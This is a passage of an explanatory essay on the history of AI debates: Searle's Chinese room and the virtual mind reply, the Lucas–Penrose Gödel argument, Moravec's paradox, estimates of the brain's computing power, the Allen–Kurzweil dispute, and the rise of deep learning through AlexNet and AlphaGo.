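The philosopher David Cole developed a better reply, which concerns whose answers the room gives. Suppose the people outside write, in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The replies would not describe Searle or be influenced by his memories, beliefs or tastes. If running the program does create a mind that understands Chinese, that mind is not Searle's, and his ignorance of Chinese is no evidence that it doesn't exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the virtual mind reply. Penrose,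 among others, found it very implausible that a separate understanding could arise in this way without affecting the person doing the work. But the reply requires only that this be possible, since Searle claimed to have ruled it out. It leaves him with a strong intuition instead of a proof, though it does not show that the room understands anything.

The intuition may not be reliable either. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland compared the room to a man who waves a magnet in the dark, sees no light, and concludes that light cannot consist of electromagnetic waves. The waves he makes oscillate far too slowly to see. A person carrying out a language program by hand would also be enormously slower than a computer, so our intuition about the room may be a poor guide to a fast machine.

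In 2001 the computer scientist Robert Damper dismissed the whole debate because a program that could hold a conversation like a person was still science fiction. Language models have removed that objection. They work quite differently from Schank's programs, whose knowledge people had written in by hand. This difference avoids Dreyfus's main argument but does not affect Searle's Chinese room argument, because a person with enough time could do a neural network's arithmetic on paper without knowing what any of the numbers stood for.

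The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in 2024 ChatGPT first answered that it understood English words and then, when asked about Searle, that it lacked genuine comprehension. Neither answer is good evidence of whether it understands, because a model trained on human writing will produce claims of both kinds. Better performance would not settle the question either, because Searle's argument already assumed perfect performance. Schank himself changed sides, and by 2015 he held that no computer could understand what someone told it.

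Separating performance from understanding makes the dispute easier to follow. Performance is what a machine gets done, such as answering questions correctly or winning games, and people can measure it from outside. Understanding, as Searle used the word, means knowing what the symbols are about. In everyday speech, people use the word for both. A teacher who says that a pupil doesn't understand fractions usually expects the pupil to get new problems wrong. A critic who says the same of a language model may be making a similar prediction, which a test can check. But if the critic would say it however well the model did, he is making Searle's point, which test scores can neither support nor refute.

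### Gödel's theorem and the Lucas–Penrose argument

Lucas claimed to have found something no machine could do. He based this claim on a theorem about formal systems that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms with fixed rules for deriving theorems from them, and it is consistent if its axioms and rules yield no contradiction.

For any formal system F strong enough for simple arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G that amounts to "F does not prove this sentence". Suppose F did prove G. Proofs can be checked step by step, so F could also prove that G has a proof. But that is the opposite of what G states, so F would contradict itself. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G, and since that is what G states, G is true.

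Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued from this as follows:

1. A machine has a limited number of kinds of operation and built-in assumptions, so the statements it can produce as true correspond to the theorems of some formal system F.
2. If F is consistent and includes simple arithmetic, the machine cannot produce F's Gödel sentence G as true.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true.
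4. So the person can do something that this machine cannot.
5. The same goes for any other machine that anyone proposes, so the human mind is not a machine.

Adding G to the machine's axioms, the obvious response, creates a new machine with a new formal system and a new Gödel sentence. Even a machine that automatically adds one Gödel sentence after another has a further one that it never adds. Lucas compared the argument to a game in which his opponent must first name one definite machine, and Lucas then finds a sentence it cannot prove.

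Lucas's argument is about behaviour, because it denies that a machine can do everything a mind can do. But he accepted that a machine might do better than a human mind "in nearly all respects", and he agreed that the question it could not answer was trivial. He wanted to show that minds and machines differ, which required only one difference.

The main problem is the claim that a person can see that G is true. Gödel proved that G is true if F is consistent, and F itself can prove that much. To conclude that G is true, the person also has to know that F is consistent, and Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. If F describes the person's own mathematical reasoning, then to do better than F the person would have to know that this reasoning contains no hidden contradiction. Nobody has shown that human mathematical reasoning is consistent,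 and mathematicians sometimes accept false proofs. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ, and Percy Heawood found the mistake only eleven years later.

Lucas answered that people correct their mistakes when they notice them, whereas a truly inconsistent system could prove any statement, because in ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction. This is a reasonable reply, but only a partial one. People can hold a contradiction they haven't noticed without believing everything, and being confident that one's reasoning is consistent does not prove that it is.

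Raatikainen argues in *Remarks on the Gödelian Anti-Mechanist Arguments* that this objection puts the emphasis in the wrong place, and that the real question is whether people can always tell if a given formal system is consistent. They can for weak systems of arithmetic, but there is room for doubt about the usual axioms of set theory. For some stronger axioms, the main evidence of consistency is that no one has found a contradiction yet.

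Lucas's argument requires that people can always tell whether a formal system is consistent, and Goldbach's conjecture shows how demanding that is. The conjecture states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If it is false, some even number is a counterexample, and a weak system of arithmetic can confirm this by calculation. Adding the conjecture to that system therefore produces a contradiction if the conjecture is false and none if it is true. Anyone who could always tell whether a system was consistent could immediately settle the conjecture and every other statement of the same form, which mathematicians cannot do. Raatikainen suggests that some consistent system may prove everything people could ever prove, yet be too complicated for them to judge whether it is consistent, and Gödel's theorems do not rule this out.

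Penrose tried to get round these problems. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the version from his 1994 book *Shadows of the Mind*, which runs roughly like this:

1. Suppose that some formal system F captures all my powers of reasoning.
2. I know that my reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths. So F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the assumption that I am F.
3. I therefore know that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
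4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove that sentence.
5. But on this assumption my reasoning is F′, so F′ both can and cannot establish the sentence.
6. Therefore no formal system captures my powers of reasoning.

The doubtful claim in this argument is that a person knows their own reasoning is sound. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that this claim leads to a contradiction even without assuming that the person is a formal system. Penrose replied that individual errors don't matter because mathematicians can correct them and reach "unassailable" truths. Drew McDermott, who in 1984 had worried about an AI bust, found this notion too vague to support the argument. Mathematicians had also been sure of Kempe's proof, which turned out to be flawed.

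Penrose then concluded that consciousness depends on quantum processes that no computer could imitate, and that these occur in microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells. If the argument from Gödel fails, there is little reason to believe this. Gödel himself concluded more cautiously from his theorem that either the human mind surpasses any finite machine or there are mathematical problems the mind can never solve.

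Machines that prove hard theorems, as some did in 2026, do not refute Lucas, because he accepted that a machine could be better than people at almost everything in mathematics. They do show how little of mathematics depends on the one sentence he said a machine could not prove. Language models also fit his description of a machine badly. They sometimes produce false statements and contradict themselves, so if all their output counts as theorems, the system is inconsistent and Gödel's theorem does not apply to it. Lucas would have said that such a machine is not a model of a mind. But people also make mistakes, and these systems, like people, can check their work and correct some of their errors.

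### Moravec's paradox

The things machines could not do in the 1980s were much more ordinary than recognising a Gödel sentence. In 1988 Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, and "difficult or impossible" to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Brooks and Minsky made similar remarks in that decade, and the observation became known as Moravec's paradox. As an argument about AI, it comes to this:

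1. Step-by-step reasoning, which people find hard, takes very little computation.
2. Seeing, walking and handling objects, which people find easy, take an enormous amount, most of which the brain does without our noticing.
3. Therefore a machine can equal adults at reasoning and still be far from equalling a small child at everything else.

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been under pressure to see and move well for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract thought is recent, and people are not very good at it. *Ripples and Puddles* (Moravec, 2000) compares calculation to small ripples on a deep, turbulent pool, which appear only when the water is calm. People calm the water imperfectly, by concentrating hard. Ripples are much easier to make in a shallow pan, which is why an abacus handles numbers better than human memory does.

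Moravec used the word "impossible", but he expected machines to see and walk once computers became fast enough. His argument is mainly a warning against judging how close human-level AI is by how well machines do at tasks that impress people. It puts no limit on machines' behaviour and is not about whether they understand.

The record up to the early 2000s mostly supported him, since computers had mastered chess while robots could do little but navigate. In the 1990s Brooks and the philosopher Daniel Dennett set out to build Cog, a humanoid robot meant to speak and handle objects. According to Dreyfus, it met none of its goals and ended up in a museum. Dennett told Dreyfus that the project had been progressing toward every goal, but more slowly than expected, and blamed the failure on a shortage of graduate students.

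Newell doubted Moravec's paradox even before it had its name. In a 1983 history of AI, which the encyclopedia entry *Moravec's paradox* quotes, he called it a "myth" that the higher kinds of reasoning were relatively easy to automate and the skills people share with animals very difficult. There is a good case for his view. Draughts, chess and intelligence tests have fixed rules and clear answers. The programs that could handle them failed at open-ended reasoning, such as following a story or deciding what matters in a legal dispute, as thoroughly as they failed at walking. Machines could also manage some perception quite early, and were reading cheques in 1996. So the real division may have been between narrow, well-defined tasks and open-ended ones.

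Later systems support Newell more than Moravec on this point, because general reasoning turned out to need a lot of computation. Neural networks became good at recognising images and speech some years before they could hold a sensible conversation, and training the networks that can converse took far more computation than training those that read digits. Moravec was closer to right about movement, since robots have learned to handle objects more slowly than language models have learned to write. That could be because handling objects needs more computation, as he thought, or because people have left behind an enormous amount of text and very few detailed recordings of their hand movements.

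### Which arguments bear on surpassing people

Searle's argument bears only on whether a machine would have a mind, so it doesn't count against the claim that AI has surpassed human abilities, which is about performance. A machine could diagnose illnesses, write books and do physics better than anyone alive, and Searle could still maintain that it understood nothing.

Lucas's argument does concern performance, but it matters little, because a machine could fail to prove one sentence of logic and still be superintelligent. The argument also requires people to know more about whether formal systems are consistent than anyone has shown they do.

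Dreyfus's argument matters far more, because almost every job requires a sense of what is relevant. Machines that could not acquire this sense would remain narrow, however fast they became. Dreyfus was right that programmers would not write it down as rules, which helps explain why expert systems failed. But that was no reason to expect learning systems to fail too. The only reason he gave for that was his further claim that a sense of relevance requires a body, and language models have made this claim hard to believe for work done in words.

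Moravec's paradox concerns the order in which machines overtake people at different abilities, so the date when they surpass humans depends on which abilities are counted. Someone who includes cooking a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen will put that date later than someone who counts only desk work. The paradox also left room for optimism, which Dreyfus's argument did not. If machines could not see or walk because they did far less computation than the brain, faster computers would help, and people could try to estimate how fast those computers needed to be.

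## Why did some expect computing power alone to close the gap?

Moravec had been trying to estimate that speed since the early 1970s, when he worked on computer vision with McCarthy as his adviser. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that the laboratory's computer was far too slow to judge distances from pairs of camera images in real time, a small part of what a nervous system does. McCarthy, by contrast, wrote that existing computers were already sufficient, and joked that AI needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. His view went further than the Dartmouth proposal, which had named programs as the major difficulty.

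People who reasoned from hardware argued that however much computation a human brain does must be enough for human intelligence. Computers were getting faster at a fairly steady rate, so one could work out when they would do as much. Hardly anyone thought speed was all a machine needed. Moravec and Kurzweil, the best-known supporters of the argument, accepted that someone also had to develop the software, but they expected this to happen fairly soon after the hardware arrived. The philosopher Nick Bostrom reasoned similarly in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), where he made a case for superhuman AI within the first third of the 21st century.

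An early version of the forecast failed. In a 1978 essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec estimated that computers were about a million times less powerful than the brain. He thought electronics could close the gap in ten years and machines might equal people by the next decade.

### From the retina to the brain

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, worked the estimate out again from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He chose it because scientists understood it unusually well and because robot vision programs did a similar job. About a million nerve fibres run from the retina to the brain, and he took each one to report an edge or a movement in its own small patch of the image, about ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. So:

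- 1,000,000 patches × 10 times a second × 100 instructions = 10⁹ instructions per second for the retina.
- The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, and 10⁹ × 100,000 = 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the brain.

That is 100 trillion instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second), the unit Moravec used.

Moravec checked his figure for the brain against chess. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer would have needed about 16,000 instructions for each. That made Deep Blue equivalent to roughly 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check is weak because nobody had measured that share independently, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded about as plausible.

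Moravec's explanation for AI's slow progress is more persuasive. Between 1960 and 1990, computers became about a hundred thousand times more powerful, but the machine running a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS. The first AI laboratories had some of the largest computers in the world. As money became tighter and research groups multiplied, they bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. By the mid-1980s, a researcher had a $10,000 personal workstation that still ran at 1 MIPS, while Moravec estimated that even a housefly had the equivalent of about 100 MIPS. After 1990, the power available to an AI program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to read print, recognise speech and steer cars. Chess programs had improved throughout the earlier period because computer companies lent their best machines for the publicity.

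If Moravec was right, the founders' failures were poor evidence about what machines could do. But in an exchange published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998), the economist Robin Hanson pointed out that if progress depended on the typical researcher's computer, one could speed it up greatly by firing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. Moravec's paper contains a partial answer. The largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of the brain's power, and he expected their successors in ten years to be more than powerful enough. But he thought nobody would dedicate a $20 million machine to imitating one person when millions of real people were available for much less. He thought AI would have to wait until the hardware cost about $1,000, which he expected before 2030.

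### Other methods, other numbers

In 2005 Kurzweil repeated the retina calculation, scaling up by weight instead of volume, and added two more estimates. Software that located sounds as well as people do needed about 10¹¹ calculations per second. The regions that do this job hold at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons, which again gives about 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. A simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, a region that helps control movement, needed about 10⁴ calculations per second for each neuron. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, which gives 10¹⁵. To be safe, he used 10¹⁶. He thought copying a particular person's mind might require modelling every neuron in detail, which would take 10¹⁹.

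The size of these differences didn't worry him. Since he expected computers to keep speeding up exponentially, he calculated that an estimate a thousand times too low would delay the date by only about eight years, and one a billion times too low by about twenty-one. His forecast could therefore withstand a large error in the estimate, but speed might have been the wrong thing to measure.

The most careful estimate is in Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), for which he consulted more than 30 experts on behalf of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He measured speed in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers a computer does per second. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to do any cognitive task a brain can do, given the right software, and he put the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed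 at under 10%.

Carlsmith's main method is to count the signals that neurons send each other. He explains in a summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), that the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and that a neuron fires once every one to ten seconds, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to imitate the effect of each signal, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Modeling what determines whether each neuron fires adds a similar amount. Carlsmith guessed that learning and the brain's slower chemical signals would not add much more, though he stressed that the science was far from settled.

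He also reworked Moravec's calculation and found that the result varies widely with the assumptions. Besides detecting edges and movement, the retina does things like adapt to changes in light and anticipate where a moving object will be. Neural networks that predict the retina's signals seem to need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure for the retina. The brain is between a thousand and a million times "larger" than the retina, depending on whether one compares volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Moravec's retina figure therefore gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the whole brain, and the neural-network figure gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰.

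Estimates based on energy are no firmer. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. Given that minimum, an ideal computer running on the brain's power supply of about 20 watts could do at most 7 × 10²¹ ordinary FLOP/s, according to Carlsmith. *Brain limits* starts instead from the energy a nerve impulse uses to travel one millimetre, about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules, and concludes that a 10-watt brain can manage at most 2 × 10¹⁵ such steps a second. The first limit is about three million times higher because it assumes an ideal machine rather than real nerves.

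The highest estimates of the computing power needed to match the brain come from people who want to copy the brain itself. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists published estimates from 10¹² to 10²⁸ FLOPS, including three by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom for emulating a brain at different levels of detail. Much of this spread comes from disagreement about what "matching the brain" means. Carlsmith compares the question to asking how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge. You can work out how many bricks would be enough to build a bridge that carries the same traffic, but no single number of bricks is equivalent to the steel.

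The table compares some of these estimates with the fastest supercomputers. It treats an instruction, a calculation and a FLOP as roughly equivalent, which is crude but matters little because the estimates differ by factors of ten or more.

| Estimate for the brain | Operations per second | First supercomputer that fast |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, from the retina | 10¹⁴ | Blue Gene/L, 2005 |
| Carlsmith, probably enough | 10¹⁵ | Roadrunner, 2008 |
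| Kurzweil, with a safety margin | 10¹⁶ | K computer, 2011 |
| Carlsmith, top of his main range | 10¹⁷ | Summit, 2018 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, least detailed emulation | 10¹⁸ | Frontier, 2022 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, more detailed emulations | 10²² and 10²⁵ | None so far |

These forecasts were very good about hardware. Moravec had said that the supercomputers of about 2008 would be more than powerful enough, and the fastest one was ten times as fast as his estimate required. Kurzweil had correctly expected a supercomputer to reach 10¹⁶ early in the 2010s. Cheap machines also arrived roughly on time. By 2020 a $10,000 GPU, a chip first made for graphics, could do up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and by 2022 a $1,600 graphics card for video games came close. El Capitan, the fastest supercomputer as of 2024, does more than 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and the data centres companies now build for AI do far more at lower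 precision.

### Simulating neurons

If computers had become as fast as brains, an obvious thing to try was running a model of a brain on them. In November 2009 Dharmendra Modha of IBM announced a simulation on the scale of a cat's cortex, the outer layer of the brain, in *The Cat is Out of the Bag and BlueMatter* (2009). The technical paper, *The Cat is Out of the Bag* (Ananthanarayanan, Esser and colleagues, 2009), describes a model with a billion neurons and 10 trillion synapses, running on a supercomputer with 147,456 processors. The model filled nearly all of the machine's 144 terabytes of memory, or about 14 bytes per synapse. Modha said it ran 100 to 1,000 times slower than real time, according to press coverage quoted in a blog post, *Cat brain simulator game over* (2009). The blogger added that the simulation presumably did not behave like a cat's brain.

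The neuroscientist Henry Markram, who ran a competing project in Lausanne called Blue Brain, wrote an angry open letter to IBM accusing Modha of deceiving the public. IBM's model treated each neuron as a single point, with no branches and hardly any of the chemistry of a real cell. Markram argued that researchers had been simulating neurons like these for decades, and that anyone with a big enough computer could simulate a billion of them. He had a stake in the matter, since Blue Brain's selling point was its much more detailed neurons, but his objection was fair. A cat's brain differs from a billion simple units mainly in how its neurons are connected and what they have learned, and the IBM model captured very little of either. Markram himself said in 2009 that a detailed simulation of a human brain was possible within ten years, but nobody built one in that time.

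In 2013 researchers from Japan and Germany used the K computer, which had reached Kurzweil's figure two years earlier, to simulate 1.73 billion neurons with 10.4 trillion synapses. They connected the neurons at random because they wanted to test the software and hardware, not to reproduce an actual brain. The computer took 40 minutes to simulate one second of activity, so it ran 2,400 times slower than real time with fewer than 2% of the neurons in a human brain. At the same efficiency, simulating 100 billion neurons in real time would have required a computer more than 100,000 times as powerful.

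These results don't refute Moravec, although they seem to contradict the view that 10¹⁴ or 10¹⁶ operations per second would be enough. His estimate allowed only about 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he wrote was probably too little to simulate a real one. He was assuming efficient programs that did the same job as groups of thousands of neurons, as a robot's edge detector does the retina's job without imitating its cells. The simulations tested copying the brain, which took a great deal of computing power. It was also unclear what to copy. Scientific American's *Artificial brains are imminent not* argues that brains may process information at many levels above and below the synapse, in codes that nobody has deciphered.

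### Kassan, Allen and Kurzweil's reply

The sceptics thought software was the real obstacle. In *A.I. Gone Awry*, a 2006 article for *Skeptic* magazine, Kassan calculated that if each of the thousand trillion synapses in the human cortex needed just one line of code, a program to simulate it would be 25 million times as long as Microsoft Windows. Large software projects often fail, so he put the chance of finishing this one at effectively zero. He argued that faster chips would not help because "Moore's Law doesn't apply to software". (Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years.) He added that after about 40 years of studying the worm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons, scientists still had no working computer model of its nervous system.

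Kassan considered the possibility that the program would be fairly simple, with all the complexity in the data about each neuron and synapse, but he thought the distinction was unimportant. This was his biggest mistake, because the strengths of the connections in an artificial neural network are data, and training sets them automatically. By 2020 the largest language models had more than a hundred billion of these numbers, none of them typed in by a programmer. His complaint about testing has lasted better. He wrote that nobody could check such a network on every possible input, or repair it in the ordinary way when it went wrong, because its behaviour comes from all the connections together. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* reports that researchers can now simulate some small nervous systems whole, but mammal-scale brains only in simplified form.

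Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft who had set up that institute, made a more careful case in October 2011. He and the computer scientist Mark Greaves were answering Kurzweil's forecast of a "singularity" by 2045, a time when machines would far surpass human intelligence and change life beyond recognition. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out their reasoning roughly as follows:

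1. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware.
2. There are three ways to get the software: understand the brain scientifically, duplicate a brain without fully understanding it, or build something equivalent from scratch.
3. Understanding the brain by 2045 would take a huge acceleration in neuroscience, but each advance reveals more complexity and makes the next one harder.
4. Duplicating a brain fails for a similar reason, since even a perfect scan would not tell you how the parts behave.
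5. AI research is far from building an equivalent from scratch, and it meets the same growing complexity.

Allen and Greaves called this growing difficulty the "complexity brake". They explained why a scan would not be enough with an example quoted in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*. A complete diagram of a bird's anatomy will not let you simulate its flight unless you also know how its parts work together.

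Paul Allen had said that exponential trends are not physical laws and hold only until they stop. In *Kurzweil responds* (2011), Kurzweil answered that a trend can be reliable even when no single project is, just as a gas behaves predictably although each of its molecules moves at random. When engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes, they switched to a different technology and computers kept improving. This is a decent defence of the hardware forecast, but Allen's main doubts were about software. Longer extracts from both men appear in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011).

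On software, Kurzweil argued that the brain must be simpler than it looks. He reasoned that its design is in the genome, which comes to only tens of millions of bytes once repetition is removed. Since the brain has about 100 trillion connections, most of its structure must consist of repeated patterns. The biologist PZ Myers had rejected this argument a year earlier in Gizmodo's *Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain*. He said that the genome holds a set of molecular tools, not a design for the brain, and that a brain develops as cells respond to one another and to their surroundings, through processes that scientists barely understand. Myers was right that nobody can work out the brain's design from the genome, and even a short set of instructions can be extremely hard to discover. But Kurzweil needed only the weaker claim that a fairly simple design could acquire most of its complexity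 through learning. He made that claim too, noting that experience adds a great deal of information to brains and that AI systems could gain it in the same way.

Neural networks later developed along those lines, with a fairly short program and a very large number of learned connections. This was Allen's third route, building something from scratch, and AI Impacts had already noted that he gave too little evidence that it would be slow. He also wrote that such software would require "a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition", but it did not. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) quotes the neuroscience researcher Leo Kozachkov, who calls artificial neural networks "huge simplifications" of real ones. Allen was right that people would be slow to understand the brain. Kurzweil had expected that understanding to guide AI, so both were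 wrong about what AI needed.

### Running and training

Computers reached Moravec's speed in 2005 and Kurzweil's in 2011, and nothing like human-level AI appeared in either year. An important reason is that both men had estimated the speed needed to *run* an intelligent program. Producing one by learning takes far more computation, because the network has to run over and over while training adjusts its connections. Carlsmith's full report gives the example of a network that needs about 10¹⁰ operations to classify one photograph but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. On a 500-MIPS machine like the ones AI researchers had in 1998, classifying a photograph would have taken about 20 seconds, and training the network more than 600 years.

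Moravec anticipated part of this. He predicted in 1998 that supercomputers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own computer, would learn from large collections of examples, and that manufacturers would then copy the results into many cheap machines. This is close to how companies now make and sell AI. But he didn't use this idea in his forecast, which depended on when computing speed equal to a brain's would cost $1,000. The idea also undermines his reason for thinking nobody would spend a supercomputer on AI. A $20 million machine is a bad investment if it imitates one person, but it may be a very good one if it trains a program that millions of people can use.

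Multiplying the brain's estimated speed by time gives the total number of operations it performs. At Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ operations per second, a person's brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in its first thirty years. Roadrunner, the fastest supercomputer of 2008, would have needed about thirty years to do as many, so even a perfect learning program running on it would have learned no faster than a person. Developers first used more than 10²⁴ operations to train a single model in the early 2020s, shortly before language models became useful for a wide range of work. That date fits the record far better than 2005 or 2011. The match is probably partly luck, since the brain figure could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction, and a network may need many more examples than a child to learn the same thing.

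## How did growing computing power produce more capable AI after 2010?

Before 2010, few neural network researchers could get enough computing power for training. They then found that GPUs could provide it cheaply.

### What training computes

Each unit in a neural network does simple arithmetic. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, show the sum for a unit that receives signals from three others. In slightly simplified notation it is:

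x = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + w₃y₃

Here y₁, y₂ and y₃ are the signals, and w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the strengths of the connections that carry them. The unit passes on x if x is positive and zero otherwise. Deep learning uses networks with many layers of such units. In a network that recognises photographs, the first layer receives the colour values of the pixels and the last gives a probability for each possible label.

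The connection strengths are random at first, so the answers are useless. Training repeats four steps:

1. The computer runs a small batch of examples through the network, from the first layer to the last. This is the forward pass.
2. It compares the answers with the correct ones and calculates the loss, a number that is high when the network gave the correct answers a low probability.
3. It works back from the last layer to the first and calculates, for every connection, how much the loss would change if that connection were slightly stronger. This is the backward pass, and the method is backpropagation, which applies the chain rule from calculus over and over.
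4. It changes every connection a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

Krizhevsky and his colleagues went through a set of 1.2 million photographs about 90 times in batches of 128, which took about 840,000 rounds, one per batch.

In the forward pass, each connection takes one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations, because the computer has to calculate how the loss depends on each connection and on each signal from the layer before. Training therefore takes about six operations per connection for every example.

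Most of this arithmetic can happen at the same time, because the calculations for units in the same layer don't depend on one another, and neither do those for different photographs in a batch. An ordinary processor is good at working through long, varied lists of instructions, a few at a time. A GPU has hundreds of simpler processors, which game programmers use to calculate the colours of many pixels at once. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence*, computer scientists realised that they could use GPUs for other work, such as training neural networks. Nvidia, which made the chips, noticed and created CUDA, a platform for running general-purpose programs on them.

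### AlexNet

Alex Krizhevsky, a doctoral student of Hinton's in Toronto, used CUDA to write the network now known as AlexNet, and the team entered it in the 2012 ImageNet contest. ImageNet is a collection of over 15 million photographs, which people hired online had labelled by what they show. The contest gave entrants about 1.2 million of them, in 1,000 categories, for training. Each program then made five guesses about every new photograph and scored an error if none was right. AlexNet's error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

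The team trained the network in five to six days on two GTX 580s, graphics cards that people bought for gaming. Each card had only 3 gigabytes of memory, so the team put half of the network's units on each. The winning error rate of 15.3% came from averaging seven networks, two of which had first been trained on all 15 million photographs, so the whole entry took much more computing than training a single network. But a single network had an error rate of 18.2%, which would also have won easily.

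A later reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* has a prologue that describes what vision researchers had believed until then. The leading computer vision conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and his collaborators because it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Most specialists thought that people had to design such systems by hand, using a detailed understanding of the task, and that a network could never learn the task just from photographs labeled with the names of the things in them.

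AlexNet quickly changed researchers' minds about neural networks, and almost everyone in the next year's ImageNet contest used them. By 2017 many entrants had error rates of about 5%, and the organisers ended the contest. Opinion had changed only about the method, though, since AlexNet could do nothing but label photographs and was as narrow as Deep Blue.

AlexNet also shows why a network's size and its training data have to grow together. A network with more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, nearly all of them connection strengths) can represent finer distinctions, such as those between similar breeds of dog. But it can also overfit, which means it memorises its training photographs and does badly on new ones. Picking one label out of 1,000 supplies about 10 bits of information, so 1.2 million labels supply about 12 million bits, too few to determine AlexNet's 60 million parameters.

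The team worked around this shortage in two ways. They trained on shifted and mirrored copies of each photograph, which multiplied the training set by 2,048, although the copies were very similar. They also switched off a random half of the units in some layers at every training step, so that no unit could depend on particular others. The network's size mattered, since removing any middle layer raised the error rate by about two percentage points. All their experiments suggested that they could improve the results simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets.

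### Sixteen thousand processor cores

Earlier in 2012 a team from Google and Stanford had presented a much larger network. *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011) describes a model with a billion connections, trained for three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 ordinary processor cores. The team gave it 10 million unlabeled still images from YouTube videos and trained it to compress and then reconstruct each one.

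Some units learned to respond to particular kinds of object. The best face detector among them could tell faces from other pictures with 81.7% accuracy, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no face". Other units responded to cats' faces and to human bodies. When the team removed every image in which a standard program found a face and retrained the network, the best unit's accuracy fell to 72.5%, which showed that the network had learned about faces from the videos.

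The team then trained the network further, with labels, to sort ImageNet photographs into 22,000 categories. Its first guess was right 15.8% of the time, a 70% improvement on the previous best. This score is not comparable with AlexNet's, because the contest AlexNet won had far fewer categories and allowed five guesses. Google's network used 1,000 machines, while a university group trained AlexNet, the network that changed researchers' minds, on two gaming cards. AlexNet needed less equipment partly because it ran on GPUs and partly because it learned from labels throughout. Training on unlabelled data, as Google had done, became more important later, when developers wanted to use more text than anyone could label.

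AlexNet had about 630 million connections. (It had fewer parameters than connections because it used the same connection strengths at many positions in a photograph.) Its training compute was therefore:

6 × 630 million connections × 1.2 million photographs × 90 passes ≈ 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

Blue Gene/L, the supercomputer that reached Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power in 2005, could in principle have done this in little more than an hour. The world's fastest computers had therefore been powerful enough for years. This partly supports Moravec's view that progress depended on the machines AI researchers had. The support is only partial because researchers in 2005 also had no ImageNet to train on.

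### From AlphaGo to AI supercomputers

The methods that worked for chess had not worked well for Go. A Go player has around 250 legal moves in a typical position, compared with about 35 in chess, so Lighthill's combinatorial explosion sets in much sooner. It is also hard to write a rule for judging who is ahead. AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, used neural networks for both problems. One network picked out a few promising moves and another estimated the chance of winning from a position, so the program had to search only a tiny share of the possible continuations. AlphaGo learned first from records of human games, then by reinforcement learning in games against versions of itself.

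AlphaGo beat the European champion in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. Many specialists had expected a machine to win eventually, but not for at least another ten years, so IEEE Spectrum overstates a little when it lists Go among the games that people had thought machines could not win. AlphaGo was also evidence against the complaint that heuristics could not contain the combinatorial explosion. In Go they could, once a network learned them from millions of positions instead of people writing them. AlphaGo could only play Go, so it changed opinions about what learning could achieve more than opinions about general intelligence.

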